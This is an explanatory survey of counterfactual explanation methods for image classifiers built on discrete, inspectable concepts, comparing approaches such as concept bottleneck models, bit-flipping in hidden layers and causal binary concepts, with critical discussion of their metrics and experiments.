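# Discrete, inspectable concepts for counterfactual explanation of image classifiers

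## Concepts, counterfactual queries and what an explanation must show

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a label such as "zebra" to a picture. It computes the label through a very long calculation on pixel values, and a person can learn almost nothing about why the picture got that label by reading through the calculation. A counterfactual explanation identifies something about the picture that, if it were different, would have led the network to another label. For example, without the stripes, the network would not have output "zebra". Several research groups have built systems that give such explanations using a small set of properties, each either present or absent, and that let a person inspect what each property represents.

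### What a heat map leaves open

A more familiar kind of explanation is the heat map, or saliency map, which marks the pixels that counted most towards the label. *SketchXplain* (2026) notes that such maps remain in wide use. They show where the important pixels are, but not what about them mattered. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bird, the Northern Flicker. The map for this prediction highlights the head, particularly a black eye and a red stripe, but does not show whether the stripe's colour, its shape or both counted. The maps for the paper's bird classifier almost always highlighted the head or upper body, whatever the bird, so a reader learns little from the location alone.

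A general property like colour is not located at particular pixels, so a heat map does not usually highlight it, and people may overlook it. In the user study in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw heat maps mentioned legs and tails more often, and colour and background less often, than participants who saw no maps.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) put heat maps to a harder test in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, so that a network could use either the picture or the caption, and then tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out which they used. Fifty online workers looked at heat maps and rated how much the picture and the caption had each mattered to the network. The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, where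 guessing gives 50%, and the workers were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. This is a poor result for a method whose appeal is that anyone can read it, though the test covered only two networks and two kinds of map.

Achtibat and colleagues trained one classifier to rely on a black border around the image and another to ignore it, then asked people to judge from explanations whether the border had influenced a prediction. Their concept explanations pair a heat map for each internal feature with example images of what that feature responds to. With these, people correctly identified 89.1% of the cases where the border mattered and 72.6% of those where it did not. The figures were 74.9% and 52.6% with Grad-CAM, a standard heat map method, and 53.7% and 49.7% with Integrated Gradients, another heat map method. A border has a definite location, which ought to suit heat maps,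 so the gap is somewhat stronger evidence for concept explanations than it first appears. But participants rated the concept explanations the least clear of all the methods.

### Counterfactuals made of image regions

The smallest pixel change that alters an image's label can be too slight for people to see, in which case it explains nothing to them. Kim and colleagues made unnoticeable changes to a picture that was not of a zebra, and the network then classified it as a zebra with 99% confidence.

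Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, therefore restricted the changes they allowed. Take a photo that the network labels Crested Auklet and another that it labels Red Faced Cormorant. The earlier layers of the network turn each photo into a grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers about one region; for their bird classifier the grid had 7 × 7 cells. The method copies one cell from the cormorant's grid over one cell of the auklet's, runs the remaining layers, and notes the score for cormorant. It tries all 2,401 pairs of cells, keeps the best swap, and repeats until the label changes. In symbols, the edited grid is

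f(I\*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′),

where f(I) and f(I′) are the two grids, a is a list of zeros and ones marking the cells to replace, P says which cell goes where, and ∘ multiplies cell by cell. The aim is to have as few ones in a as possible. Changing the label took 7.4 swaps on average when the other species was a random one, and 5.3 when it was a similar one.

Goyal and colleagues call their explanations "faithful by design" because they come directly from the network under study, without a second model. That is fair, but the swaps take place in the grid of numbers, and the pasted-together pictures in the paper are only illustrations, so there may be no photograph that would produce the edited grid. The benefit to people is also uncertain. Graduate students learning to tell birds apart scored 78.77% with these explanations, 74.29% with heat maps and 71.09% with neither, and the advantage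 over heat maps reached a confidence level of only 51%. A swapped beak also does not show whether colour, length or curvature made the difference. *CX-ToM* (2021) similarly criticises both heat maps and region swaps, arguing that pixel-level explanations do not work well for people, who need explanations at the level of concepts.

### Concepts and codes

Here, a concept is a property that images or objects can share, such as "striped". *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that takes an image and returns the degree to which the concept is present, from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). A user can specify a concept by labelling images or, as Kim and colleagues do, by collecting examples, such as a set of photos of striped things and a set of random photos for contrast.

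In an example from *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the raw score for "dalmatian". This explanation shows what the network detected in the ox's coat as well as where, while a heat map alone would show only where.

A network represents an image internally as a list of numbers, or code. Each entry in a continuous code can take any value on a scale, while each entry in a discrete code is either an on/off value or one symbol from a fixed list. A discrete concept is one stored in a discrete code. It is inspectable if a person can examine its meaning through examples, comparisons or generated images.

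Many of the methods learn their codes with an autoencoder. Jeffares and Liu (2025), in *An Introduction to Discrete Variational Autoencoders*, describe this as a pair of networks: an encoder compresses the input into a short code, and a decoder tries to rebuild the input from the code. In a variational autoencoder (VAE) the encoder outputs probabilities, and the program draws the code at random from them before decoding. Training makes the following quantity small:

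−E[log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

Here x is the image, z is the code, q(z | x) is the probability the encoder assigns to each code given that image, and p(z) is a distribution that the designer picks in advance. The first term is large when the decoder reconstructs the image badly. The second is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and it is large when q(z | x) is far from p(z). The usual VAE samples its codes from normal distributions, so they are continuous. A discrete VAE samples each entry of the code from a finite set of values, which can be just on and off. The decoder also helps with inspecting such an entry, since one can switch it, decode the new code, and see what changes in the image.

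A built-in explanation comes from a network that computes its label from concepts. A post-hoc explanation uses concepts to explain a network that has already been trained, without changing it. Kim and colleagues favour the post-hoc approach for users who already have a model that performs well, but they say the difficulty is ensuring that the explanation correctly reflects what happens inside the model.

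### A toy zebra classifier

Suppose a classifier has just two on/off concepts and computes

score = 3 × stripes + 1 × hooves − 2,

with the class being zebra when the score is above zero. A photo shows both stripes and hooves, so the score is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, and the class is zebra.

A counterfactual query asks what the output would be if one or more concepts were different. A forward query specifies the change and asks for the result. For example, if the stripes were absent, the score would be 0 + 1 − 2 = −1, and the class would no longer be zebra. This answer comes from an intervention, which means setting a concept to a chosen value and recomputing whatever depends on it.

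A backward query fixes the result and looks for the smallest change that produces it. Here, the result is that the photo no longer counts as a zebra. Of the three alternatives, removing the stripes gives −1, removing the hooves gives 1, and removing both gives −2. Removing the stripes is the smallest change that works, so it is the counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) credits the general form to Wachter and colleagues, who in 2017 defined counterfactual explanations as the solution to an optimisation problem that answers a "why not" question.

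Removing the hooves cannot change the class in this classifier, because the score is positive with stripes and negative without them, whether or not there are hooves. But hooves have a positive weight, so methods that divide the score among the concepts will give them a share. One such method, occlusion, measures how much the score drops when a concept is set to zero. It gives 3 to stripes and 1 to hooves, which together with the constant −2 add up to the score of 2. Kůr and colleagues prove that the shares always add up in this way when the score is a weighted sum plus a constant. The division is therefore complete and correct, yet it gives hooves a share even though changing them would not alter the label. Similarly, "spotted" supplied over half of the ox's dalmatian score, but this does not show whether a plain ox would have got a different label, because the label also depends on the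 scores of the other classes.

The example also shows an advantage of a discrete code. If both concepts could take any value from 0 to 1, the backward query would no longer have one obvious answer. The smallest change would be to lower stripes from 1 to 1/3 if we add up the changes, or to set stripes to 0.4 and hooves to 0.8 if we measure straight-line distance. It is also hard to say what an animal with hooves at 0.8 would look like. With k on/off concepts there are 2ᵏ settings, and so 2ᵏ − 1 alternatives to the present one (3 for two concepts, 1,023 for ten). The number of possible queries is finite, and for a small k a program can run them all. Small nudges make little sense in such a code. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) tried them on a VAE whose code consists of entries from a fixed codebook, and each nudged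 value snapped to the nearest entry. It proposes swapping one entry for another instead.

### Three ways for an answer to be wrong

A counterfactual explanation can be computed correctly from a concept that was misdetected. Suppose the explanation is that a photo was classified as a zebra because of its stripes, and would not have been without them. If the photo actually shows a horse in the shadow of a fence, the detector may wrongly output stripes = 1, which makes the score 2 when it should be −1. A person who notices the error can correct the concept value and recompute the class.

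The network may also not use stripes as claimed. Suppose the formula is only a summary fitted to a much larger network, and that network actually relies on dry grass. Most zebra photos show both stripes and dry grass, so the formula and the network agree on nearly every photo. If the stripes are removed, however, the formula predicts a change of label that the network does not make. *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* (Tran, Akimoto and colleagues, 2021) raises a similar concern about planes, since sky appears in many pictures of planes but may not cause the prediction "plane". Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation is true of the computation it claims to explain.

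Post-hoc methods that rebuild a layer of the network from a concept code are exposed to this failure because, strictly speaking, they explain the network with the rebuilt layer, not the original. Kůr and colleagues show that the two networks' outputs differ, on average, by at most the reconstruction error times a constant that measures how sharply the later layers react to changes in their input. This guarantee is useful, but the average is taken over a chosen set of inputs. If these are ordinary photos, it gives little assurance about a code with the stripes switched off and everything else unchanged, because ordinary photos may never produce such a code. Faithfulness therefore needs to be tested directly.

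The remaining possibility is that "stripes" is the wrong name for the symbol. In this case, a network learned the symbol without labels and a person named it "stripes" after looking at a few examples, but it is on for any strong parallel lines, including barcodes and fences. The answer can then be entirely faithful and still mislead. Concept alignment is the degree to which a learned concept picks out the same things as a category that people use. A single photo is not enough to distinguish poor alignment from misdetection, because a symbol that is on for one fence may be an isolated error or may stand for parallel lines in general.

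Training on labels does not remove the problem. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, examined networks trained on labelled concepts and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. Leakage can also occur, meaning that a concept's value carries information beyond the concept it names. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace this to the training, which rewards a component for predicting its concept but does not require it to encode only that concept.

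### Changing a value, an image or the world

The question "What if the stripes were absent?" is also ambiguous because the change can be made to the concept value, the image, or the world that produced the image. One can change the concept value by setting stripes to 0 in the formula and leaving hooves at 1, without using an image. One can change the image by painting out the stripes and running the network again from the pixels. The detectors then recompute every concept, so a clumsy edit that smudges the legs may switch off hooves as well. One can also ask how the world would have been different if the animal had no stripes. It might have been a horse, with a longer mane and a stable behind it.

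*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) describes counterfactual reasoning as changing the attribute of interest while holding all else constant. It illustrates this with a well-known hiring study in which faculty members favoured John over Jennifer when their CVs were identical except for the name. A name can be changed without affecting the rest of a CV, but an animal's stripes can't be separated so easily from its other properties. A counterfactual question about the world therefore needs some account of which properties cause which others, such as a causal graph over the concepts.

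### Seven cases

Of the seven approaches in the table, three discover discrete concepts without concept labels. *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018), a forerunner of work on hidden layers, trained autoencoders on a classifier's activations and required the reconstructed activations to produce the same label. Tran and colleagues learn binary variables that represent the contents of an image, and *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) learns discrete codes for the properties of objects.

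The other four start mainly from named concepts. Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. It predicts concepts first, then predicts the class from them, and a later variant also generates counterfactuals. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes CounTEX, a method for trained classifiers that takes a list of concept words and gives each a weight in altering the network's representation of the image. Causal concept models add dependencies among the concepts. Most of the seven answer a query by changing values inside a network, but Tran and colleagues generate a changed image, and the causal models come closest to answering a question about the world.

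| Case | Concepts | What the explanation is about | How a query gets its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary codes in a hidden layer | Discovered | A trained classifier | Flip a bit, rebuild the layer, run the remaining layers |
| Binary concepts with a causal effect | Discovered | A trained classifier, seen only from outside | Flip a switch, generate a new image, classify it |
| Neural Concept Binder | Discovered | A classifier that reads the concept code | Replace a symbol, run the classifier again |
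| Concept bottleneck model | Labelled | The network itself | Set a concept, recompute the class |
| Counterfactual bottleneck model | Labelled | The network itself | The network generates concept values that give another class |
| Named concepts for a trained classifier | Named through words or example images | A trained classifier | Shift the internal representation along a concept, compare outputs |
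| Causal concept model | Mainly labelled | A network with dependencies among its concepts | Set a concept, recompute the concepts that depend on it, then the class |

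## Flipping binary codes in a classifier's hidden layer

A classifier's last hidden layer comes one step before the label. In *Latent Space Explanation by Intervention*, Gat, Lorberbom and colleagues (2022) compress this layer's activations (the numbers it outputs) into a string of bits, flip bits, and check whether the label changes. The method needs no concept labels because it learns the bits from the activations.

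The photos come from CelebA, a large collection of celebrity faces labelled with 40 yes/no attributes. Gat and colleagues report results for three of these, "smiling", "attractive" and "big lips", and train a separate classifier for each. Each classifier has six convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones.

### From activations to bits and back

Let φ(x) be the activations that photo x produces after the first fully connected layer, and let f be the one remaining layer. A query then runs as follows.

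1. Run the photo through the classifier as far as φ(x).
2. Encode φ(x) as a code z of n bits, using the encoder of a discrete VAE.
3. Decode z into reconstructed activations φ′(x), which should be close to φ(x).
4. Flip bits in z and decode again, which gives altered activations ψ(x).
5. Feed φ′(x) and ψ(x) to f and compare the labels.
6. Draw a face from φ′(x) and another from ψ(x) with a separate image generator, and look for the difference.

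The classifier stays unchanged. Gat and colleagues chose a late layer because such layers hold mostly information about the label. This makes the code easier to learn but limits what it can reveal. For example, if an earlier layer detected bared teeth but passed on only that the person is smiling, no bit in the code would represent teeth.

### Training through an on/off choice

A neural network learns by using gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each weight would change the error, to adjust its weights. This is difficult when the network contains bits, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves a bit unchanged and occasionally flips it. *Discrete Variational Autoencoders* (2016) identifies this as the reason VAEs with discrete codes had been hard to train.

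Gat and colleagues get around this problem with the Gumbel-softmax trick, which *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) and *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) introduced in the same month. *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020) describes the method, which draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each option, computes the noise −log(−log u), and adds it to the logarithm of the option's probability. Picking the option with the larger total selects each option with exactly its own probability. The method replaces this hard pick with a soft one by dividing the totals by a "temperature" and turning them into shares that add up to 1.

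Suppose the encoder gives a bit an 80% chance of being on, and the noise is −0.5 for "on" and 1.2 for "off". Adding the noise to the log of each probability gives −0.72 for "on" and −0.41 for "off", so the bit is off in this sample. The soft version of the bit is 0.42 at temperature 1 and 0.04, nearly fully off, at temperature 0.1. The soft value changes smoothly with the encoder's weights, so training can use its gradient. However, *The Concrete Distribution* notes that these gradients are biased for the original problem with hard bits, so the program is solving a slightly different problem.

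### Making the generator use what the classifier uses

Gat and colleagues train the VAE first and hold it fixed while they train the image generator, so that the bits do not start storing photo details unrelated to the layer. The generator learns to rebuild the original photo from φ′(x). This training alone does not make the generator rely on the same activations as the classifier's last layer, so they add a penalty.

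The penalty starts from a measure of how strongly a function h reacts to one activation,

I(h) = E[h′(z)² / h(z)],

where z varies randomly around the activation's actual value and h′ is the slope of h. Computing this for every activation gives one list of numbers for the generator g and another for the last layer f. Training then minimises

reconstruction error + λ / (I(g) · I(f)),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The product of the two lists is large when both have large entries in the same places, so the generator does better if it reacts to the activations that sway the label.

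With the penalty, the cosine similarity between the two lists (1 means that they point the same way) rose from 0.43 to 0.84 for smiling, from 0.37 to 0.80 for attractive and from 0.51 to 0.85 for big lips. These increases are less impressive than they look because the penalty rewards very nearly the quantity being measured. Two networks can also react to the same activation but use it differently. For example, a high value might raise the classifier's score for smiling but make the generator draw longer hair. Gat and colleagues show the effect on pictures of one unsmiling person. After the flip, the generator trained with the penalty draws a smile with teeth, and the one trained without it does not.

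### Results on faces

| Measure | Smiling | Attractive | Big lips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with φ(x) | 92.10% | 79.08% | 85.20% |
| Accuracy with φ′(x) | 91.80% | 78.66% | 80.33% |
| Same label from φ(x) and φ′(x) | 98.08% | 95.98% | 89.70% |
| Label changes after the flip | 98.86% | 97.08% | 92.13% |

The bits preserve nearly all the information the last layer needs to classify "smiling" and "attractive". But for "big lips", compressing and rebuilding the activations changes the label of about one photo in ten before any bits are flipped, so explanations of those photos start from a label the classifier didn't give the original.

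The five-point loss of accuracy for big lips is also larger than it seems. Gat and colleagues count 48,785 faces with big lips and 113,985 without, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 70% of the time. If the test photos have a similar mix, the classifier is 15 points more accurate than that program with its own activations, but only 10 points more accurate with the rebuilt ones.

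A likely cause is that the VAE learns to match the activations by squared error, which gives errors of the same size equal weight whether or not the activation decides the label. The 2018 work on autoencoded activations guarded against this by also requiring the label to stay the same. Discreteness may not be the cause by itself. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* compared VAEs and found that the one with a discrete codebook had the smallest reconstruction error.

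### Which bits does the flip change?

The flip rates are the main evidence that the bits matter to the classifier, but it is unclear whether they measure the effect of flipping one bit or the whole code. Gat and colleagues say in their discussion of related work that they study "a single flip that shifts the predicted class". In their results, they say that the prediction changes "when the discrete representation is flipped", which sounds like the whole code. They kept both wordings in the version published at the AAAI conference, and neither version's main text gives the number of bits.

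Suppose they flip every bit. To see what could happen, imagine that the score is a weighted sum of the bits,

s = b + Σ wᵢzᵢ.

Turning every zᵢ into 1 − zᵢ changes the score s to (2b + Σ wᵢ) − s, reflecting it about a fixed point. If that point lies near the threshold between the classes, almost every label changes, even if no single bit has much influence. This is only an analogy, because the real decoder is not a weighted sum, but it shows that a rate of 98.86% could arise without any bit representing a concept. In that case, we would learn only that the opposite code tends to belong to the opposite class.

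Suppose instead that they flip the same single bit for every photo. That would be a much stronger result, because one bit would control the label of nearly every face. But in the last hidden layer of a yes/no classifier, such a bit most plausibly encodes the label itself. The counterfactual would then be that the classifier would not have labeled a face as smiling if the smiling bit had been off, which is true but doesn't explain the classification.

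They might also search each photo's code for any bit that changes the label. Each success would then be a counterfactual explanation with the smallest possible change, though the success rate would depend on how many bits there were to try. A table comparing each bit's flip rate with the rate for randomly chosen bits would resolve the ambiguity. I suspect the whole-code reading is right for the table, because the faces drawn after a flip often differ in age or sex as well as expression, but I can't confirm this from the text.

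Training optimizes the bits to reconstruct activations but not to influence the label, whereas Tran and colleagues train their binary concepts to have a causal effect on the classifier.

### What the faces can show

The bits have no names, so a viewer has to guess the concept by comparing two blurred, generic faces. For the "attractive" classifier, the faces produced from images of three people of different ages, skin colours and sexes all show a young woman, who looks older after the flip. Flipping changes the skin colour for the "big lips" classifier and the apparent gender for the "smiling" classifier. Gat and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether these are biases.

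They may not even be properties of the classifier. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that a late layer has lost most of what was in the photo, so the generator has to fill in the rest. It naturally does so by drawing the typical face that goes with the code. If the smiling people in the training photos are mostly women, the generator will draw a woman for "smiling", even if the classifier uses only the mouth.

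*A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (2020) has a similar problem with continuous factors. It maps a hidden layer to a set of factors through an invertible network, so no information is lost, then changes one factor and maps the result back. But increasing or decreasing "beardiness" in an autoencoder's representation also changed the apparent gender in three of the four examples shown, because beards and gender are correlated in the data.

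Gat and colleagues test for gender bias by deliberately training two smile classifiers on skewed data. They describe one training split as 70% smiling women and 30% non-smiling men, and the other as 70% smiling men and 30% non-smiling women. Taken literally, gender alone would give the right answer in both. With the first classifier, the faces generated for "smiling" look female and those for "not smiling" look male. The second classifier gives the reverse, so the pictures follow the planted bias. But the text does not specify whether the generator learned from the same skewed photos. If it did, it would produce this pattern even for a classifier that ignored gender. Training the generator on balanced photos and changing only the classifier would have been a cleaner test.

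The check with edited photographs is better evidence because it runs the complete, unaltered classifier on an actual image. Gat and colleagues used StyleCLIP, a program that edits pictures according to a text prompt, with prompts such as "old face" or "female face". Changing the gender raised one smiling score from 0.05 to 0.58 and lowered another from 0.82 to 0.03. Changing the age moved one attractiveness score from 0.28 to 0.51 and another from 0.60 to 0.40. Changing the skin colour moved one big-lips score from 0.26 to 0.68 and another from 0.24 to 0.10. All but the last of these six scores crossed 0.5. Six examples don't show how often such edits change the classifier's answer, and an edit towards "female face" may also turn up the corners of the mouth, which could itself change the smiling score.

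### Reversing one component of an embedding

Work from 2026 applies the same idea to large pretrained vision models and produces much sharper pictures. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, start from the embedding of an image, which is the list of numbers that a model such as CLIP (trained to match images with captions) outputs for it. They describe the embedding as a combination of directions, each with a coefficient, and reverse the sign of one coefficient. If v is the direction and c its coefficient, the new embedding is

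z′ = z − 2cv.

Moving an embedding along a direction is the continuous counterpart of flipping a bit. The directions come from labelled attributes or, without labels, from the main ways the embeddings vary. A diffusion decoder then uses the new embedding to turn noise into an image in small steps. The noise is recovered from the original photo, so pose and background mostly carry over.

Bender and Morik used these reflections only to look at what the components stand for. Their flip rates come from another edit, which moves the embedding along a direction until the score of a linear stand-in for the classifier is exactly reversed, so the stand-in's prediction always changes. They then generated the images and counted a success only if both the real classifier and a separately trained copy of it gave the new label. For a hair colour classifier on CelebA, 42.0% of the images passed, and even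 for a classifier that was itself linear in the embedding and needed no stand-in, only 49.0% did. By contrast, Gat and colleagues obtained their 98.86% by feeding the altered activations straight into the last layer, and they report no test of the classifier on the faces they generate.

In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (October 2026), Bender, Kunz and colleagues replaced the reflection with a move to the coefficient's lowest or highest value in a set of validation images. They did this because a fixed step is too small to matter for some images and takes others beyond anything in the data. They allowed two attempts per image and compared the results with SCE, which searches for each change by gradient steps.

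| Task | Successful flips, new method | Successful flips, SCE | Images per second, new method | Images per second, SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square (synthetic) | 81.9% | 92.1% | 47.8 | 0.02 |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | 58.9% | 96.5% | 14.3 | 0.02 |
| Tumour in tissue (Camelyon17) | 58.3% | 43.0% | 0.35 | 0.02 |

The new method is far faster than SCE, but on faces it flips far fewer labels. Bender and colleagues argue that SCE often succeeds by painting masks and textures on faces, which can fool both the classifier and its copy. They prefer to test whether the counterfactuals help repair a classifier that relies on a shortcut, such as judging hair colour by sex. They retrain the classifier on images in which only the shortcut has changed, then measure how much of the remaining error disappears on balanced test images. On CelebA, the new method removed 35.5% of the error and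 SCE removed 23.4%. On the synthetic squares, SCE removed 90.6% and the new method 77.0%. The SCE figures for CelebA and Camelyon17 come from a single run each.

Bender and colleagues use a stricter way of counting flips. They searched a public dictionary of 6,144 directions for those used by a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats, whose training photos they had chosen so that a jet of water distinguished the fireboats. A flip counts as "verified" only if the real classifier changes its label for the generated image and a fresh embedding of that image shows that the intended coefficient moved the right way. The water jet direction changed the stand-in classifier's label 444 times and the real classifier's 109 times, and 92 flips were verified. Another direction, automatically named "hertfordshire", changed the stand-in's label 309 times but had only 4 verified flips. It would have ranked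 second if only flips inside the representation had been counted.

Even a verified flip does not establish what the direction means. In a classifier of freight and passenger cars, a direction named "tracks" turned out to represent a central view down a receding railway line rather than rails in general. The edits often recomposed the whole scene and sometimes left no railway car in it. The paper's first author judged what these directions meant, and Bender and colleagues list a blinded study with human viewers as future work.

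## Binary concepts chosen for their causal effect on a classifier

Tran and colleagues want to explain a classifier's labels in the form "X is Y because it has A and B and lacks C", with a program that finds A, B and C in unlabelled pictures. For example, a person might say that a letter is an E because it has a bottom stroke and a middle stroke and lacks a stroke closing its right side. They train a picture generator with a few on/off switches, and reward it when the switches affect the classifier's label for the generated picture. Flipping a switch adds something to the picture or removes it, and the whole classifier then runs on the result, instead of only its last layer.

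### Switches and variants

The generator is the decoder of a VAE. For each concept i, a switch γᵢ is 1 if the concept is present in the picture and 0 if it is absent. A continuous variable αᵢ, the variant, records what the concept looks like when it is present, such as the length of the bottom stroke. The decoder receives only the product of the two,

ψᵢ = γᵢ × αᵢ,

so an absent stroke has no length. Further continuous variables, written β, cover changes to the whole picture, such as slant and width. The model for letters had three switches, one variant for each, and seven β variables.

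Tran and colleagues give the variants a normal distribution folded at zero and shifted upwards, so that αᵢ is never below 0.5. With an ordinary normal distribution, αᵢ could be close to zero, and turning the switch on would then barely change the picture.

The split between switches and variants helps a reader tell which changes should affect the label and which should not. For example, an E is still an E if it is slanted or has a short middle stroke.

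### The training objective

Training makes the following sum small:

VAE loss + λ₁ × preference penalty − λ₂ × I(γ; Y).

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts.

The usual VAE loss keeps the generated pictures similar to the data. The causal part of the method comes from *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020), which also explains why similarity to the data matters. It would not help a loan applicant to hear that the bank would have approved the loan if he had made a negative number of late payments.

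I(γ; Y) is the mutual information between the switches and the classifier's output, which measures how much the switch settings reveal about the label. It is zero if the label's probabilities are the same for every setting and highest if the setting determines the label. With six equally common letters, the maximum is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

The preference penalty expresses what the user counts as a readable concept. The user writes a function that scores the difference between the picture with concept i switched off and the same picture with it switched on. Tran and colleagues prefer switches that change few pixels and that either add brightness or remove it, but not both. They also require "on" to mean that the pixels are present. No method can separate such factors from unlabelled data without some assumption, which the penalty supplies.

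### When mutual information measures causal influence

Mutual information normally measures correlation, so the dry grass in zebra photos would count even if the classifier ignored it. A causal measure has to capture how adding grass to a photo affects the classifier's label.

Information flow, which Ay and Polani introduced in 2008, does this. For switches γ and label y it is

I(γ → Y) = Σ p(γ) Σ p(y | do(γ)) log [p(y | do(γ)) / Σ p(γ′) p(y | do(γ′))],

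where the first sum runs over switch settings, the second over labels, and the one inside the logarithm over all settings γ′. The expression do(γ) stands for an intervention on the switches, whatever would normally have determined them. Replacing p(y | do(γ)) by p(y | γ) throughout turns this into ordinary mutual information.

In the causal graph that Tran and colleagues assume, the switches, variants and β variables produce the picture, and the picture alone determines the label. The switches and the label have no common cause, so observing a switch setting and imposing it give the same label probabilities. One can estimate these probabilities by fixing the switches, drawing the other variables at random, generating pictures and classifying them. If grass had a switch and stripes depended on β, the pictures would show grass both with and without stripes, and the grass switch would have no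 effect on a classifier that ignored grass.

The equality is guaranteed only if the graph is correct. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, who proved the same result for their own model, warn that the causal reading depends on their modelling decisions and that mutual information is in general correlational. The proof also does not ensure that viewers will name a switch correctly. A single switch might draw both grass and stripes, because they nearly always occur together in the data. That switch would have a large and real causal effect, but a viewer who noticed mainly the grass would misname it. The preference for small changes makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

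### The letter E

Tran and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten letters from A to F and obtained binary concepts for a bottom stroke, a middle stroke and a right stroke. For one E, removing the bottom stroke changed the classifier's output to F, removing the middle stroke changed it to C, and adding a right stroke changed it to B. So the classifier output E because the letter had bottom and middle strokes and no right stroke.

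The table extends this to all six letters, in the ideal case where every example of a letter has the same strokes. A dash marks a combination of strokes that belongs to none of the six.

| Letter | Bottom | Middle | Right | Flip bottom | Flip middle | Flip right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | on | on | B | – | F |
| B | on | on | on | A | D | E |
| C | on | off | off | – | E | D |
| D | on | off | on | – | B | C |
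| E | on | on | off | F | C | B |
| F | off | on | off | E | – | A |

It also shows why the switches should be allowed to depend on each other. Four of the six letters have a bottom stroke, and four have a middle stroke. If the two strokes were independent and the letters equally common, 4/9 of the pictures would have both, but only B and E do, which is 1/3 of the letters. An independent model would also leave out both strokes in 1/9 of its pictures, although every letter has at least one of them.

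O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assume independent factors, as standard VAEs do. Tran and colleagues object that concepts useful for classification depend on the class and therefore tend to be correlated with one another. Their causal term instead uses an estimate of how often each combination occurs, which they get by averaging the encoder's switch probabilities over the dataset:

p\*(γ) ≈ average over pictures x of q(γ₁ | x) × … × q(γ_M | x),

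where M is the number of switches. The formula treats the switches as independent within one picture, but the average need not be. If half the pictures clearly have both of two strokes and half clearly have neither, the estimate puts half the weight on each case and none on pictures with only one stroke. The program re-estimates these frequencies as the VAE learns. It makes no attempt to find out which concept depends on which.

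### From single flips to transition probabilities

A single E can be atypical, so Tran and colleagues repeat the interventions on every picture. For each class u, they take all pictures whose reconstructions the classifier labels u, set switch i to d (on or off), and generate the pictures again. The transition probability w(u → v) is the fraction of these pictures that the classifier now labels v. For example, if the classifier labels 200 pictures as E, and 180 of them become F when the bottom switch is off, then w(E → F) is 0.9 for that intervention. Each switch has one table of these probabilities for "on" and one for "off". Tran and colleagues draw the tables as graphs with an arrow for each change of class, leaving out probabilities below 0.1. The graph for the bottom stroke shows that this stroke separates E from F and B from A.

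This is more informative than a single flip rate because it shows which class the picture moves to as well as how often it moves. It still describes the classifier's behaviour on generated pictures, so if the classifier relies on a detail that the VAE fails to reproduce, no switch can reveal it.

To summarise the tables in one number, Tran and colleagues define the total transition effect (TTE):

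TTE = (1/M) Σ [w(u → v) with switch i on + w(u → v) with switch i off],

summed over all switches and all pairs of classes. The printed sum includes pairs where u and v are the same class. Taken literally, it would then always equal twice the number of classes, because the probabilities for each starting class add up to 1. The measure makes sense only if u and v differ.

With that correction, the "on" and "off" terms for each class together give the share of pictures whose label changes when one switch flips, because setting a switch to the value it already has changes nothing. The TTE is this share averaged over the switches and summed over the classes, so it cannot exceed the number of classes. In the ideal letter table, 14 of the 18 flips lead to another letter, which gives a TTE of at least 14/3, or about 4.7 out of a possible 6.

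The TTE is also a useful check on the training objective. Mutual information depends on all the switches jointly, so it can be high even if flipping a single switch on a real example rarely changes the classifier's output.

### Experiments and ablations

Besides the letters, Tran and colleagues used handwritten digits (1, 4, 7 and 9) and small greyscale pictures of clothing (T-shirts or tops, dresses and coats). They tested the parts of the objective on the digits by removing or changing one part at a time.

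Without the causal term, training found no binary concepts with a causal effect. The paper also compares the estimated frequencies p\* with the fixed, independent ones, using ten runs for each. With independent frequencies, some runs reached high mutual information but a small TTE, so the objective was rewarding an influence that hardly appeared on the actual dataset. With p\*, the two measures agreed better. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the values, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

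Without the preference term, one switch had a large causal effect but replaced a 4, a 7 or a 9 with a 1. This is a correct counterfactual in a sense, since the classifier gives the new picture a different label, but it shows only that the classifier would label a 1 as a 1. With the preference term, the program found a switch for the top stroke that distinguishes a 7 from a 1.

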